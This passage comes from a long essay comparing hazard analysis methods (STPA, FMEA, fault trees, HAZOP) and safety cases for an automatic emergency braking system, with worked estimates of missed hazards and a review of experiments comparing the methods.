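The project also shows how to combine the methods. The engineers took the software's hazards from an earlier FMEA of the whole system, used HAZOP to find the parts of the program most likely to contain defects, and then drew fault trees of those parts to locate the exact error.

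### STPA

STPA is based on a different explanation of accidents. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, treats an accident as a loss of control over the system, which can happen even if no part has failed. Analysts therefore look for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps.

Analysts first name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the braking system, the loss is death or injury. The hazard could be that the car comes too close to another road user, which the analysts can split into too close to someone ahead (H-1) and too close to a vehicle behind (H-2). Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and leaving components out of them, because naming a component this early makes it easy to overlook other causes.

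In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The driver can brake directly or leave it to the computer, which sends commands to the brakes. The radar, the detector and the wheel-speed sensors send information back to the computer. The computer uses this information to form a stored picture of the current situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. Drawing the diagram can already reveal a flaw. In this design, the computer gets no information about the vehicle behind.

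The third step is to go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For the command to brake hard, the row might read:

| Command | Not provided | Provided when unsafe | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
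| Brake hard | The computer does not brake when a person is in the car's path (H-1) | The computer brakes hard when nothing is in the path and a vehicle is close behind (H-2) | The computer brakes too late to stop before it reaches a person in the path (H-1) | The computer releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards a person (H-1) |

Each entry has to name the circumstances that make the command unsafe, and this requirement leads the analysts to hazard (b). Hard braking is the purpose of the system, so they can't call it dangerous without saying when, and the traffic behind is an obvious factor.

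Leveson and Thomas claim that the four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, since a command can hardly go wrong in any other way, but analysts may still miss relevant circumstances. They can search for these systematically too, as Becker and colleagues did by listing variables for each braking action. Three yes-or-no variables (whether a person is in the path, whether something else is, and whether a vehicle is close behind) give 2³ = 8 combinations to check. A fourth would double the number, but if nobody thinks of it, analysts can't tell from the table that it is missing.

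In the fourth step, the analysts explain what could cause each unsafe command and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. They find hazard (a) here. A sensor sticks at a low reading, so the process model underestimates the car's speed and the computer brakes too late.

The same step can turn up scenarios similar to (a) in which nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft whose wheels have locked while it is still sliding down the runway. The sensors correctly indicate that the wheels have stopped, and the brake controller may wrongly treat the aircraft as stopped too. A car on ice could have the same problem. An FMEA of the sensors might not reveal it, because the sensors are working.

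For (b), the scenario would start with a radar echo from a steel plate and a shadow that the detector misclassifies as a person. The computer's process model then contains a pedestrian, so the computer brakes hard with no information about the vehicle behind.

This last step relies heavily on the analysts' imagination. Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake is to list single causes such as "sensor failure", which turns the exercise back into an FMEA. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

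Another limit of STPA is that analysts assume the worst case and don't estimate probabilities. They can't drop an unsafe command from the table just because a safeguard exists, so the attentive driver who made the SMIRK team less worried about missed pedestrians wouldn't change the table. This protects the analysis from optimistic assumptions, but when analysts decide which scenarios to deal with first, they can rank them by the losses they lead to, not by how likely they are.

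Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the control structure also leaves out most physical relationships, such as which parts are next to each other or how a fire would spread. The diagram would normally not include the connector that both sensor cables run through. An analyst using STPA could therefore miss the same shared cause that spoiled the fault tree calculation.

### From hazards to requirements

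A hazard analysis only improves a product if somebody turns its results into requirements. In STPA, engineers start by reversing each unsafe command, so "the computer brakes hard when nothing is in the path" becomes "the computer must not brake hard when nothing is in the path". They can't test this requirement until they add numbers, such as how hard the car may brake, for how long, and how often such errors may occur. They can take some of these numbers from existing rules. For instance, a carmaker might apply the 0.25 g limit from FMVSS 127 to shadows and guardrails as well as to steel plates.

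Requirements can also conflict. Suppose the engineers require the computer to detect a person in several consecutive camera images before it brakes hard. This reduces ghost braking, but it also delays braking for real pedestrians, which makes H-1 worse. A rule against braking hard when a vehicle is close behind would be worse still, because the car might then hit a person it had recognised. The hazard analysis reveals such conflicts, but somebody still has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

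Hazard analysis can produce a great many requirements even for a well-understood system. For their braking system, which had no pedestrian detector, Becker and colleagues derived eight vehicle safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements, then used the results to propose test scenarios. At this point the risk-based process begins to resemble a compliance-based one, since the engineers have requirements to meet and tests to pass, but they derived these from the design they were analyzing.

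### Building the safety case

The developer then has to convince someone else, usually a regulator, that this work has made the system safe enough. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, complains that many safety cases contain hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables but hardly explain what they prove. He recommends Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim about the system. A strategy explains how the developer will support that claim, usually by breaking it into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also states the context in which the claims are meant to hold.

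A small argument about ghost braking could look like this:

- Goal 1: The risk from ghost braking is acceptably low.
  - Context: rural roads in daylight, with a stated limit for how often ghost braking may occur.
  - Strategy: deal with each cause that the hazard analysis identified.
    - Goal 2: A radar echo alone cannot make the car brake hard.
      - Evidence: a fault tree in which no cut set consists of a radar error alone, and a test with a steel plate.
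    - Goal 3: The detector rarely takes other objects for people.
      - Evidence: its error rate on images of rural roads that the developers did not use for training.
    - Goal 4: The car releases the brakes quickly when the radar and the detector stop agreeing.
      - Evidence: measurements on a test track.

Laying out the argument this way makes its weaknesses easier to find. A reviewer can ask whether the test images included shadows, or whether the release in Goal 4 is quick enough for a truck following behind. The reviewer might also notice that Goals 2 and 3 are not enough, because the radar and the detector could both be wrong about the same object at the same time, as with the shadowed steel plate. The developer would need another goal for that case.

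The argument is weakest at the word "identified", because the strategy covers only the causes of ghost braking that the hazard analysis found. If the analysis missed one, every goal below the strategy could be true while Goal 1 is false. Kelly's own example, the control system of an industrial press, has the same weakness, since one of its two main strategies is to show that the software is free of all identified hazards.

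Kelly separates arguments about the product from arguments about the process used to develop it. Evidence that a team followed DO-178C would support an argument about process. He reports that safety engineers usually regard such arguments as weaker, though still worth including. He also warns that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case", with all the customary chapters, but no convincing argument that its system is safe.

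### What the analysts have to supply

All four methods begin with a description of the system. This is often a list of components or a block diagram in FMEA, may be a piping and instrumentation diagram in HAZOP, and is the control structure in STPA. Fault tree analysis has no standard description, so, as Thomas points out, analysts typically work from their own mental pictures of the system, which may differ. None of the methods will add a connector that is in the real car but missing from the drawings.

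The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. If they include only what the designers can control, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, the vehicle behind is outside the braking system and is analyzed only as part of its surroundings. This is sensible because a carmaker can't redesign other people's cars, but it makes (b) easier to overlook. Teikari gives a more drastic example. An analyst could assume that a nuclear power plant always has electricity from outside, and would then never examine what happens if both the grid and the emergency supply fail.

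The guide words, worksheets and tables help people ask questions, but the answers depend on what they know. *Safety* says that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard, and suggests using accident reports and the lists in existing standards as starting points. For example, an engineer who finds the steel plate in FMVSS 127 can then ask what else might produce a similar echo.

A fault tree also needs a top event, which the analyst can take from an accident report or from another method such as HAZOP or STPA. If the event comes from another method, the fault tree analysis will miss any hazard that method missed. For example, no one will draw a tree for the vehicle behind if the HAZOP team never mentioned it.

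## What each approach can foresee in principle

A compliance-based process lists only hazards that somebody has already met or imagined. Hazard analysis lets engineers work out dangers that have never occurred, but only those that their description of the system can represent. Testing can find some of the remaining hazards, but it takes far too long to reveal those that rarely cause accidents. These limits apply even when people work carefully.

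### How much a list leaves out

Suppose a regulator has sorted the records of 200 incidents with automatic braking by type, and 30 of the incidents are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet on record:

chance of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / all incidents = 30/200 = 15 per cent.

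Of the 200 incidents in the records, 30 were the only one of their type. Each of these would have surprised someone who knew only the other 199. By this estimate, a regulator with a perfect rule for every recorded type would still be unprepared for about one in seven future incidents.

The estimate doesn't show what the unseen types are or how many people they might kill. It also depends on how the regulator sorts incidents into types. If braking for a steel plate, a shadow and a guardrail count as three types, there will be more one-off incidents than if all three count as ghost braking. A regulator who used only two types, "braked too much" and "braked too little", would probably have no one-offs and an estimate of zero, but would be no better prepared.

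New technology causes a more serious problem, because the estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the last 200. Say that those 200 involved cars with radar and hand-written software, and that carmakers then add a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Suppose 40 per cent of incidents in the new cars come from the network and are of types the old cars couldn't have had. If the rest follow the old pattern, the chance of an unseen type is

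0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.49.

The 40 per cent is invented, and nobody could work out the real figure from the old records, because no car in them had a neural network. For a technology with no incidents, the formula gives 0/0.

Good rules also change the mix of incidents that occur. Suppose the regulator expects the next 200 incidents to include 170 of known types and 30 of unseen types. If new rules prevent half of the known ones, 85 remain, and the unseen share rises from 15 per cent to 30/115, or 26 per cent. A regulator may therefore be surprised more often because its rules have prevented many incidents of known types.

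A committee can also list hazards that nobody has encountered yet. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* compares the committee's debates to building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, except that the committee generally doesn't write the argument down. Without that argument, people who follow a rule can't tell when a change in technology means it no longer fits. Whoever chose a one-metre rail for the cliff may have been thinking of adults, but an owner can't see that from reading the rule.

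Another option is to write broader rules. A National Academies committee that compared prescriptive and performance-based safety rules distinguishes requirements aimed at specific contributors to a risk from requirements aimed at catastrophic risk as a whole. A rule against any unnecessary hard braking would cover a car that brakes for a shadow, even if nobody had thought of that hazard. But the rule wouldn't help anyone find the hazard, because it wouldn't lead an engineer to test the car under a bridge.

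### What an analysis can express

Hazard analysis can foresee more hazards because engineers can imagine familiar parts combining in ways that haven't happened yet. The STPA table for the braking system helped identify the hazard involving the vehicle behind without any accident report. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* describes a much larger assessment of how a new missile defence system might launch by accident. The analysts found so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended, and the cause was a case missing from the software or an obscure timing problem.

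Leveson adds that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found these scenarios. But she created STPA, and she doesn't describe another team trying to find them with those techniques. The six-month delay is better evidence, since a military programme is unlikely to wait that long over dangers it doesn't think are real.

A risk-based process can catch mistakes that compliance can't. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that many, if not most, software-related accidents happened while the software was meeting its requirements. Checking the code more rigorously against those requirements would not have helped.

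But analysts can only find hazards that their model can describe. The condition "a person is in the path" is as vague as the SMIRK team's "missed pedestrian", and doesn't prompt analysts to ask about the person's posture.

Analysts could add conditions such as posture, clothing, rain and glare. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations for each command. At one combination a minute, eight hours a day, a team would need almost nine working years to go through them. Analysts therefore have to leave conditions out, and they have no simple count, like the number of one-off incidents, from which to estimate how much they are missing.

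### What testing can show

A test drive can reveal hazards that nobody listed or modeled, because testers will see the car hit something even if nobody foresaw the cause. However, they would have to drive for a very long time to find these hazards.

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance of no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still believable after a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

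e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, it would run for n hours without a failure less than one time in 20. After 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours.

Aviation authorities commonly expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would strictly have to start again, because they would be testing a different system.

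The calculation also overstates how much testing can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that some failures are neither random nor independent, and that brute-force testing of driverless cars is likely to miss unusual cases that matter for safety. If a situation arises on average once in ten million hours and always causes a crash, a fleet that drives three million hours has a 74 per cent chance of never meeting it (e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74). Those test hours would be of little use in another country where the same situation is common.

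Testing works much better for frequent problems. To show that ghost braking happens less than once in 100,000 hours, a carmaker needs 300,000 hours without a case, which 100 cars driving around the clock could complete in about four months. For rarer failures, engineers usually calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, as in the fault tree with two sensors. The result depends on whether the tree includes the connector that the sensors share.

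### Slow change and long experience

Airliners nevertheless crash very rarely. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that neither tests nor calculations could have established this reliability in advance. In his view, it comes mainly from slow design change and an enormous amount of service experience. A new airliner is usually similar enough to earlier ones that their record is evidence of how reliable it will be. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and engineers correct it in the others.

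The Good-Turing estimate helps explain why this could work. Slow design change keeps the source of incidents fairly stable, and long service gives unseen types of incident time to occur and be recorded. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year gathers 30 million hours in a decade. Ten years without a crash would support a claim of less than one crash per ten million hours. That rate is very low, but it is still a hundred times higher than one per billion hours.

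If Downer is right, aviation's record is weak evidence that following its rules would reveal the hazards of a radically new machine, because the industry has mostly avoided building one. His argument gives no more reason to trust hazard analysis, since a radically new design has no service record that analysts could use to correct their mistakes. He contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are fewer and less alike, so experience with one reactor is less informative about the next.

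It is hard to say how much of aviation's success came from experience, because rules, analysis and testing improved over the same decades. They may have kept early accidents rare enough for passengers to keep flying while the industry learned. Learning from service also means that people are injured or killed in the first crashes, before the industry has learned from them.

### Two worldviews

People who prefer rules and people who prefer goals often start from different assumptions, which John McDermid and Andrew Rae called "worldviews" in their 2012 paper *Goal-Based Safety Standards*. They asked whether the choice between worldviews is purely subjective or whether evidence could decide it, and reached no definite conclusion. Whether goal-based regulation brings benefits or pitfalls depends on whether its worldview holds.

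The cliff example suggests what such assumptions might be. Someone who favours the compulsory rail probably thinks that cliffs are much alike and that the regulator knows more about them than most owners do. Those who favour the goal probably think that cliffs differ, that the owner knows this one best, and that an inspector can tell a good analysis from a bad one. New technology weakens the case for the rail because the product is no longer much like earlier ones. It also weakens the case for the goal, because the inspector has never seen anything like the product and even the developer may not understand it well.

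Two years later, Rae described the paper on a mailing list for safety engineers, replying to Leveson (2014) in the thread *NYTimes*. He wrote that countries and industries differ in so many ways that it is hard to determine who is safer, let alone why. He tentatively thought that a properly made safety case should be at least as good as prescription, because even engineers who follow rules have to judge whether the rules suit the system, and prescription has no way to record that judgement. But he compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour when everyone drives at 50, because he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently makes them properly.

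### Leveson's case against safety cases

Leveson thinks safety cases have problems beyond poor execution. She advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy, and she set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it too. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will concentrate on signs that it is. She thinks reviewers have the same bias.

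Habli and colleagues, who are close to the practice, call confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, although they reject some of the other criticisms. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

Wilkinson reviewed Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts the danger but thinks she neglects the remedy, which is a regulator who rigorously challenges the argument. He had spent ten years at the British safety regulator and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was partly defending his own work. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, Hopkins (2012) makes the same point using the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006 and whose safety case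 never went to an outside regulator. He thinks a regime without competent, independent scrutiny will almost certainly fail.

This answer works only if the regulator understands the system. Leveson recalls a European regulator telling her that his industry's systems had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. She also doubts that most countries could afford enough experts. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained people to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. With a new technology, money may not be enough, because most of the people who understand it work for the developer.

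Hopkins's second answer is a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even where no rule applies. After the Texas City refinery disaster, the US workplace safety regulator wanted BP to bring its existing relief valves up to an industry standard. BP objected that the standard was only a recommended practice. Hopkins argues that under a general duty, BP would have had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable, and could not have relied on a technicality.

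Such a duty gives companies a reason to look for hazards outside the rules but doesn't help them find any. Hopkins also reports that the British regulator increasingly accepts good industry practice as proof that a company has done enough. The duty is vaguest for new technology, which has no established practice to compare with.

Other engineers replied that prescription doesn't cure the bias. Ladkin (2014), in the same thread, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it too. Another participant in the *NYTimes* discussion thought any regulatory regime was vulnerable to it. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both kinds of regime, and that the writer saw no systematic bias among assessors. That impression is weak evidence, because assessors would find it hard to notice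 a bias they share.

As noted in the replies, both approaches leave room for bias, but it enters at different points. The tester in a braking test has little to interpret, but deciding which mannequins to use took a great deal of interpretation. A fixed test therefore protects against wishful thinking about known hazards, but does very little to protect against the belief that the list of hazards is complete.

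The two sides also disagree about what past safety records show. Leveson points out that civil aviation, which has some of the best accident statistics, uses prescriptive regulation, as does the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs those submarines and they come in only a few classes, whereas oil platforms differ widely. If so, the submarine programme shows that prescription can work for a stable, uniform technology, which is close to what Downer would expect.

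Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Leveson doesn't count the US military standard MIL-STD-882 as a safety case regime because developers have to follow specific procedures, even though one of those procedures is hazard analysis. She objects to letting applicants choose their own argument for why the product is safe, but she isn't asking engineers to follow a list instead of looking for new hazards.

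### Probative blindness

Safety work can also raise confidence without being able to reveal a problem. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for when a safety activity gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. It can happen with a checklist, a HAZOP or a fault tree.

Suppose that managers are 90 per cent sure a system is safe, and that a certain test passes 99 per cent of safe systems but also 95 per cent of unsafe ones. After a pass, they should be

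(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 90.4 per cent

sure. They have learned almost nothing. If they now feel 99 per cent sure, the test has made their judgement worse, even though everybody carried it out correctly.

Rae and Alexander looked for real cases in four accident investigations, including those of the space shuttle Columbia and the Deepwater Horizon. They listed the safety activities before each accident, then excluded those that nobody had expected to reveal a problem and those that did reveal one but led to no effective action.

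Before the oil well blew out, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon tested the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. A sound seal would have kept the pressure low, but it rose in three tests. The crew decided that something else was squeezing the pipe. They then measured the pressure in a smaller pipe and accepted its steady low reading as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

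Foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank for years before the Columbia accident. A report before an earlier flight put the probability that no foam would come off one particular area at 99 per cent, but its calculation left out several known losses and treated missing records as evidence that no foam had come off. Investigators later put the chance of foam loss from that area at about 10 per cent, ten times what the report had implied.

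In an Australian home insulation programme, officials lost track of a known hazard during a risk-based exercise. Industry representatives had warned them about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the final risk register omitted training, competence and workplace safety. Four installers later died, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with the foil.

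Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this blindness. One is a shift of purpose from safety to compliance, when managers care more about whether staff completed an activity than about what they learned. Another is a strong prior belief that the system is safe, which leads people to blame a bad result on the test. The shift to compliance is an argument against compliance-based work, but a strong prior belief can affect any method. Most of the activities in their cases were tests and risk assessments, not checks against a list.

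A clear weakness of their evidence is that they chose well-documented disasters and judged the safety work in hindsight, without comparing it with similar work on projects that turned out well. They call their claims about causes cautious hypotheses. They also cite an estimate that in about 20 per cent of accidents, safety work missed a hazard it could reasonably have caught. If that is roughly right, better foresight would help prevent a minority of accidents, and preventing the rest would require better judgement or action.

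Rae proposed smaller questions that researchers could test directly: which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit safety argument helps them, and whether they find fewer problems after someone tells them that the system is probably safe.

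## Experiments and same-system comparisons of hazard analysis methods

Researchers have tested hazard analysis methods mainly in two ways. Some run experiments in which different people use different methods. Others reanalyse a system with a second method and compare the results with those of the earlier analysis. Almost all of these studies compare hazard analysis methods with each other rather than with a fixed list of requirements. They therefore can't show whether a risk-based process finds more new hazards than a compliance-based one, but they give some idea of how much a competent analysis misses.

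### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Their participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart who knew something about software in machines but had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system:

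| Group | Train doors | Anti-lock brakes | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
| B | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
| C | Fault tree | STPA | FMEA |

This arrangement prevented one strong group or one easy system from favouring the same method throughout. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of safety requirements for its software. Nobody told them what the researchers expected to find.

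| Measure | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (mean) | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Coverage of requirement types (median) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Recall was the number of requirements a group reported with one method, divided by the total reported with all three. For coverage, the researchers sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, and counted types instead. STPA scored highest on both measures and took the longest. The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but the students found no method significantly easier to understand or use than the others.

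"Recall" normally means the share of all the right answers that somebody found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner could only compare the groups with each other, because nobody knew how many requirements these systems needed. The three means add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the total counted a requirement twice if two groups had reported it. In that case, three groups would score one third each whether they each found every requirement or only one. The STPA groups wrote the longest lists, but their score of 0.443 doesn't mean that they found 44 per cent of the requirements the systems needed.

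On average, the STPA groups spent 23 per cent more time than the FMEA groups and reported 36 per cent more requirements, so the extra time may explain part of their lead. However, they used almost the whole two hours, and some might have found more requirements with more time.

The results also come from only three lists per method, because each group handed in one joint report for each task. Calculated from the published means, medians and standard deviations, the individual coverage scores were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for STPA; 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for FMEA; and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for fault trees. The best FMEA group covered as many types of requirement as the best STPA group. The types came partly from a book by Leveson, who created STPA, so the scoring may have favoured the sort of requirement STPA is designed to produce.

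Fault trees were at a different disadvantage because they are used to explain one unwanted event in depth, while the students had to produce a broad list. A low score here doesn't show that fault trees work badly for their normal engineering uses.

It is hard to say how experienced engineers would have done. Stirrup (2016), a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, says in the presentation *System Theoretic Process Analysis* that an STPA takes 9 to 100 days, and recommends a skilled leader and a team that includes operators and maintenance staff. In two hours, students can apply a method's first prompts, but they probably can't complete the slow search for scenarios at the end of STPA, where experience matters most.

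### Missing branches and disagreeing teams

A much older experiment, published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested whether people notice what an analysis leaves out. Some participants saw a full fault tree for a car that won't start, while others saw a version from which the researchers had removed several main branches. Everyone estimated what share of breakdowns belonged to each branch, including one called "all other problems". Those with the shortened tree should have put the missing causes into that last branch, but they added far too little to it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

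This suggests that an engineer given a fault tree that omits the shared connector may well consider it complete. Patrick Graydon, replying to Matthew Squair in the *NYTimes* thread of 2014, objected to using the experiments as evidence against safety cases, because the participants used the tree as an aid to another task and nobody had asked them to look for gaps in it, as a sceptical regulator would. He added that companies also present information to an assessor under prescriptive rules, so the experiments don't favour either regime.

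Graydon is right that the experiments don't measure how well regulators review safety cases. They come closer to measuring how an engineer builds on an inherited document. That document could equally be a checklist, and most checklists don't have a line for "all other problems" to remind the reader that something may be missing.

Hulme and colleagues (2021) tested the reliability and validity of STPA and two other methods for analysing whole systems. Reliability meant whether analysts reached the same results when they repeated the work, and validity meant whether the results agreed with a trusted analysis. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not significant. A longer list can contain more false alarms as well as more real hazards, so counting risks isn't enough to compare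 the methods.

Hospitals allow a better check because they record what went wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) asked two hospital teams to each do an FMEA of the same process, the use of two antibiotics. The teams mostly listed different failures. In a later study, the same researchers compared an FMEA with other evidence, including incident reports, and advised hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone when deciding which safety problems to tackle.

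Potts and colleagues (2014) compared FMEA with a structured form of brainstorming at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Each method found fewer than half of the risks that the other found. Both sets of risks also had little in common with those from staff interviews and earlier incident investigations.

Incident records can show that a team missed a hazard, since any incident missing from its analysis really happened. They are a poor test of whether the hazards the team added are real. A risk that isn't in the records may be imagined, but it may also be one that hasn't happened yet, which is what the analysis is meant to foresee.

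### The missing trial of a checklist

The most direct test would be to have some teams use a checklist and others an open-ended hazard analysis, then compare how many hazards they found. No such trial seems to have been published. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment had no checklist group. Stirrup complains that people promote STPA as superior to every other technique although they compare it mainly with fault trees and event trees, not with HAZOP or the combination of checklists and what-if questions that many plants use.

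The nearest evidence comes from software engineering. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) asked computer science students to look for faults in written software requirements. Some had a checklist, some had no particular guidance, and some followed a procedure for finding one kind of fault. The students with a checklist did no better than those without guidance. Those with a specific procedure found more faults, and they were no worse at finding faults their procedure did not target.

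That result favours guided analysis over a checklist, but the students were looking for mistakes in a document, not for ways a machine might hurt somebody. Their checklist also differed from tests like those in FMVSS 127, because a student could read a question and still overlook the fault it referred to. A car that brakes for a steel plate fails the test whether or not anyone is paying attention.

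In a trial with the braking system, researchers could choose a system that has been in service for several years, so that its problems are known, and recruit engineers who have never worked on it. Half of the teams would get the official tests, and the other half would carry out a HAZOP in the same amount of time. The researchers would then score the hazards on the official list separately from those not on it.

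The second score would be more interesting. A steel plate on the list might remind engineers of guardrails and overpass signs, or it might convince them that somebody has already dealt with ghost braking. Fischhoff and his colleagues' results with fault trees suggest that the second reaction is common, but their participants weren't searching for hazards, so this is a guess.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

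Analysts can use the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many hazards neither team found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 25, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is

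20 × 25 / 10 = 50.

Together, the teams have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different hazards, so about 15 remain unseen.

The estimate is usually too low because some hazards are easier to find than others. Imagine a system with 100 hazards. Twenty are obvious, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are obscure, and the chance is only 10 per cent. On average, each team will find 18 obvious hazards and 8 obscure ones, 26 in all. The teams will have about 17 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then

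26 × 26 / 17 ≈ 40.

The teams would have found 35 different hazards and would conclude that about five were missing, when 65 actually were. Their findings agree so well because both teams found the hazards that were easy to find.

Shared habits have the same effect. Two teams that trained at the same company and read the same manual will tend to overlook the same things. A hazard that neither team could have thought of doesn't affect the estimate. For example, if both teams' models contain only "a person", neither team could have thought of a hazard that arises from an unusual posture.

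The formula can also overestimate the number of hazards. If one team looks mainly for broken parts and the other mainly for unsafe commands, their lists may have little in common even if together they have found almost every hazard. The formula works best for two independent teams that use the same method, but most published comparisons have one analyst for each of two methods.

### Forward collision avoidance

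Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system similar to the braking system with the three test hazards. It monitors the road with radar and a camera, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, who had long industry experience, then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without having seen Sulaman's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

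This is one of the fairest comparisons available, because neither man had the other's list as a guide and none of the researchers had an inventor's stake in STPA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. According to the paper, 13 were common to both, so nine were found only with STPA and eight only with FMEA.

The detailed comparison in the same paper gives a slightly different count. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two entries in the FMEA, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 STPA hazards, and 11 others have no match. This affects the capture-recapture estimate:

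- With 13 in common, the total is 22 × 21 / 13 ≈ 36, so about six hazards are unseen.
- If each pair of FMEA entries counts as one, FMEA found 19 hazards and the total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, so about eight are unseen.

Both versions give a total of 30 different hazards. The small difference between them comes entirely from how finely someone divided the hazards. Sulaman matched the hazards himself. Beer then checked his work and found one more match, which shows that even the two people who wrote the lists could disagree about which hazards were the same.

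Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA gave similar results and complement each other. FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, although STPA's supporters claim that it finds more than older methods do. STPA was better at explaining causes, especially delayed or missing signals between components. FMEA gave each failure a risk score, which STPA doesn't provide.

Three hazards found only with STPA involve ghost braking, or braking without need, caused by a false collision assessment, a false brake signal or a fault in the brakes. Hazards found only with FMEA include an attacker who imitates a sensor and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Analysts might still find ghost braking with FMEA, since the paper uses "false brake activation" to illustrate a failure mode.

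Sulaman's STPA also rates unneeded braking as only a moderate danger, but most forms of missing or incorrect braking as catastrophic. The SMIRK team rated unneeded braking, or "ghost braking", as possibly fatal. Two teams can identify the same hazard and disagree about whether it deserves urgent attention, and a comparison that only counts the hazards each team identified will not show that disagreement.

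The STPA was not much help with the pedestrian whom the detector doesn't recognise. It attributes missing or wrong object detection to failed or malfunctioning sensors and to lost, corrupted or delayed signals. It doesn't list a detector that works as designed but fails to recognise a person. Sulaman seems to have fallen back on component failures, the usual mistake in STPA's last step.

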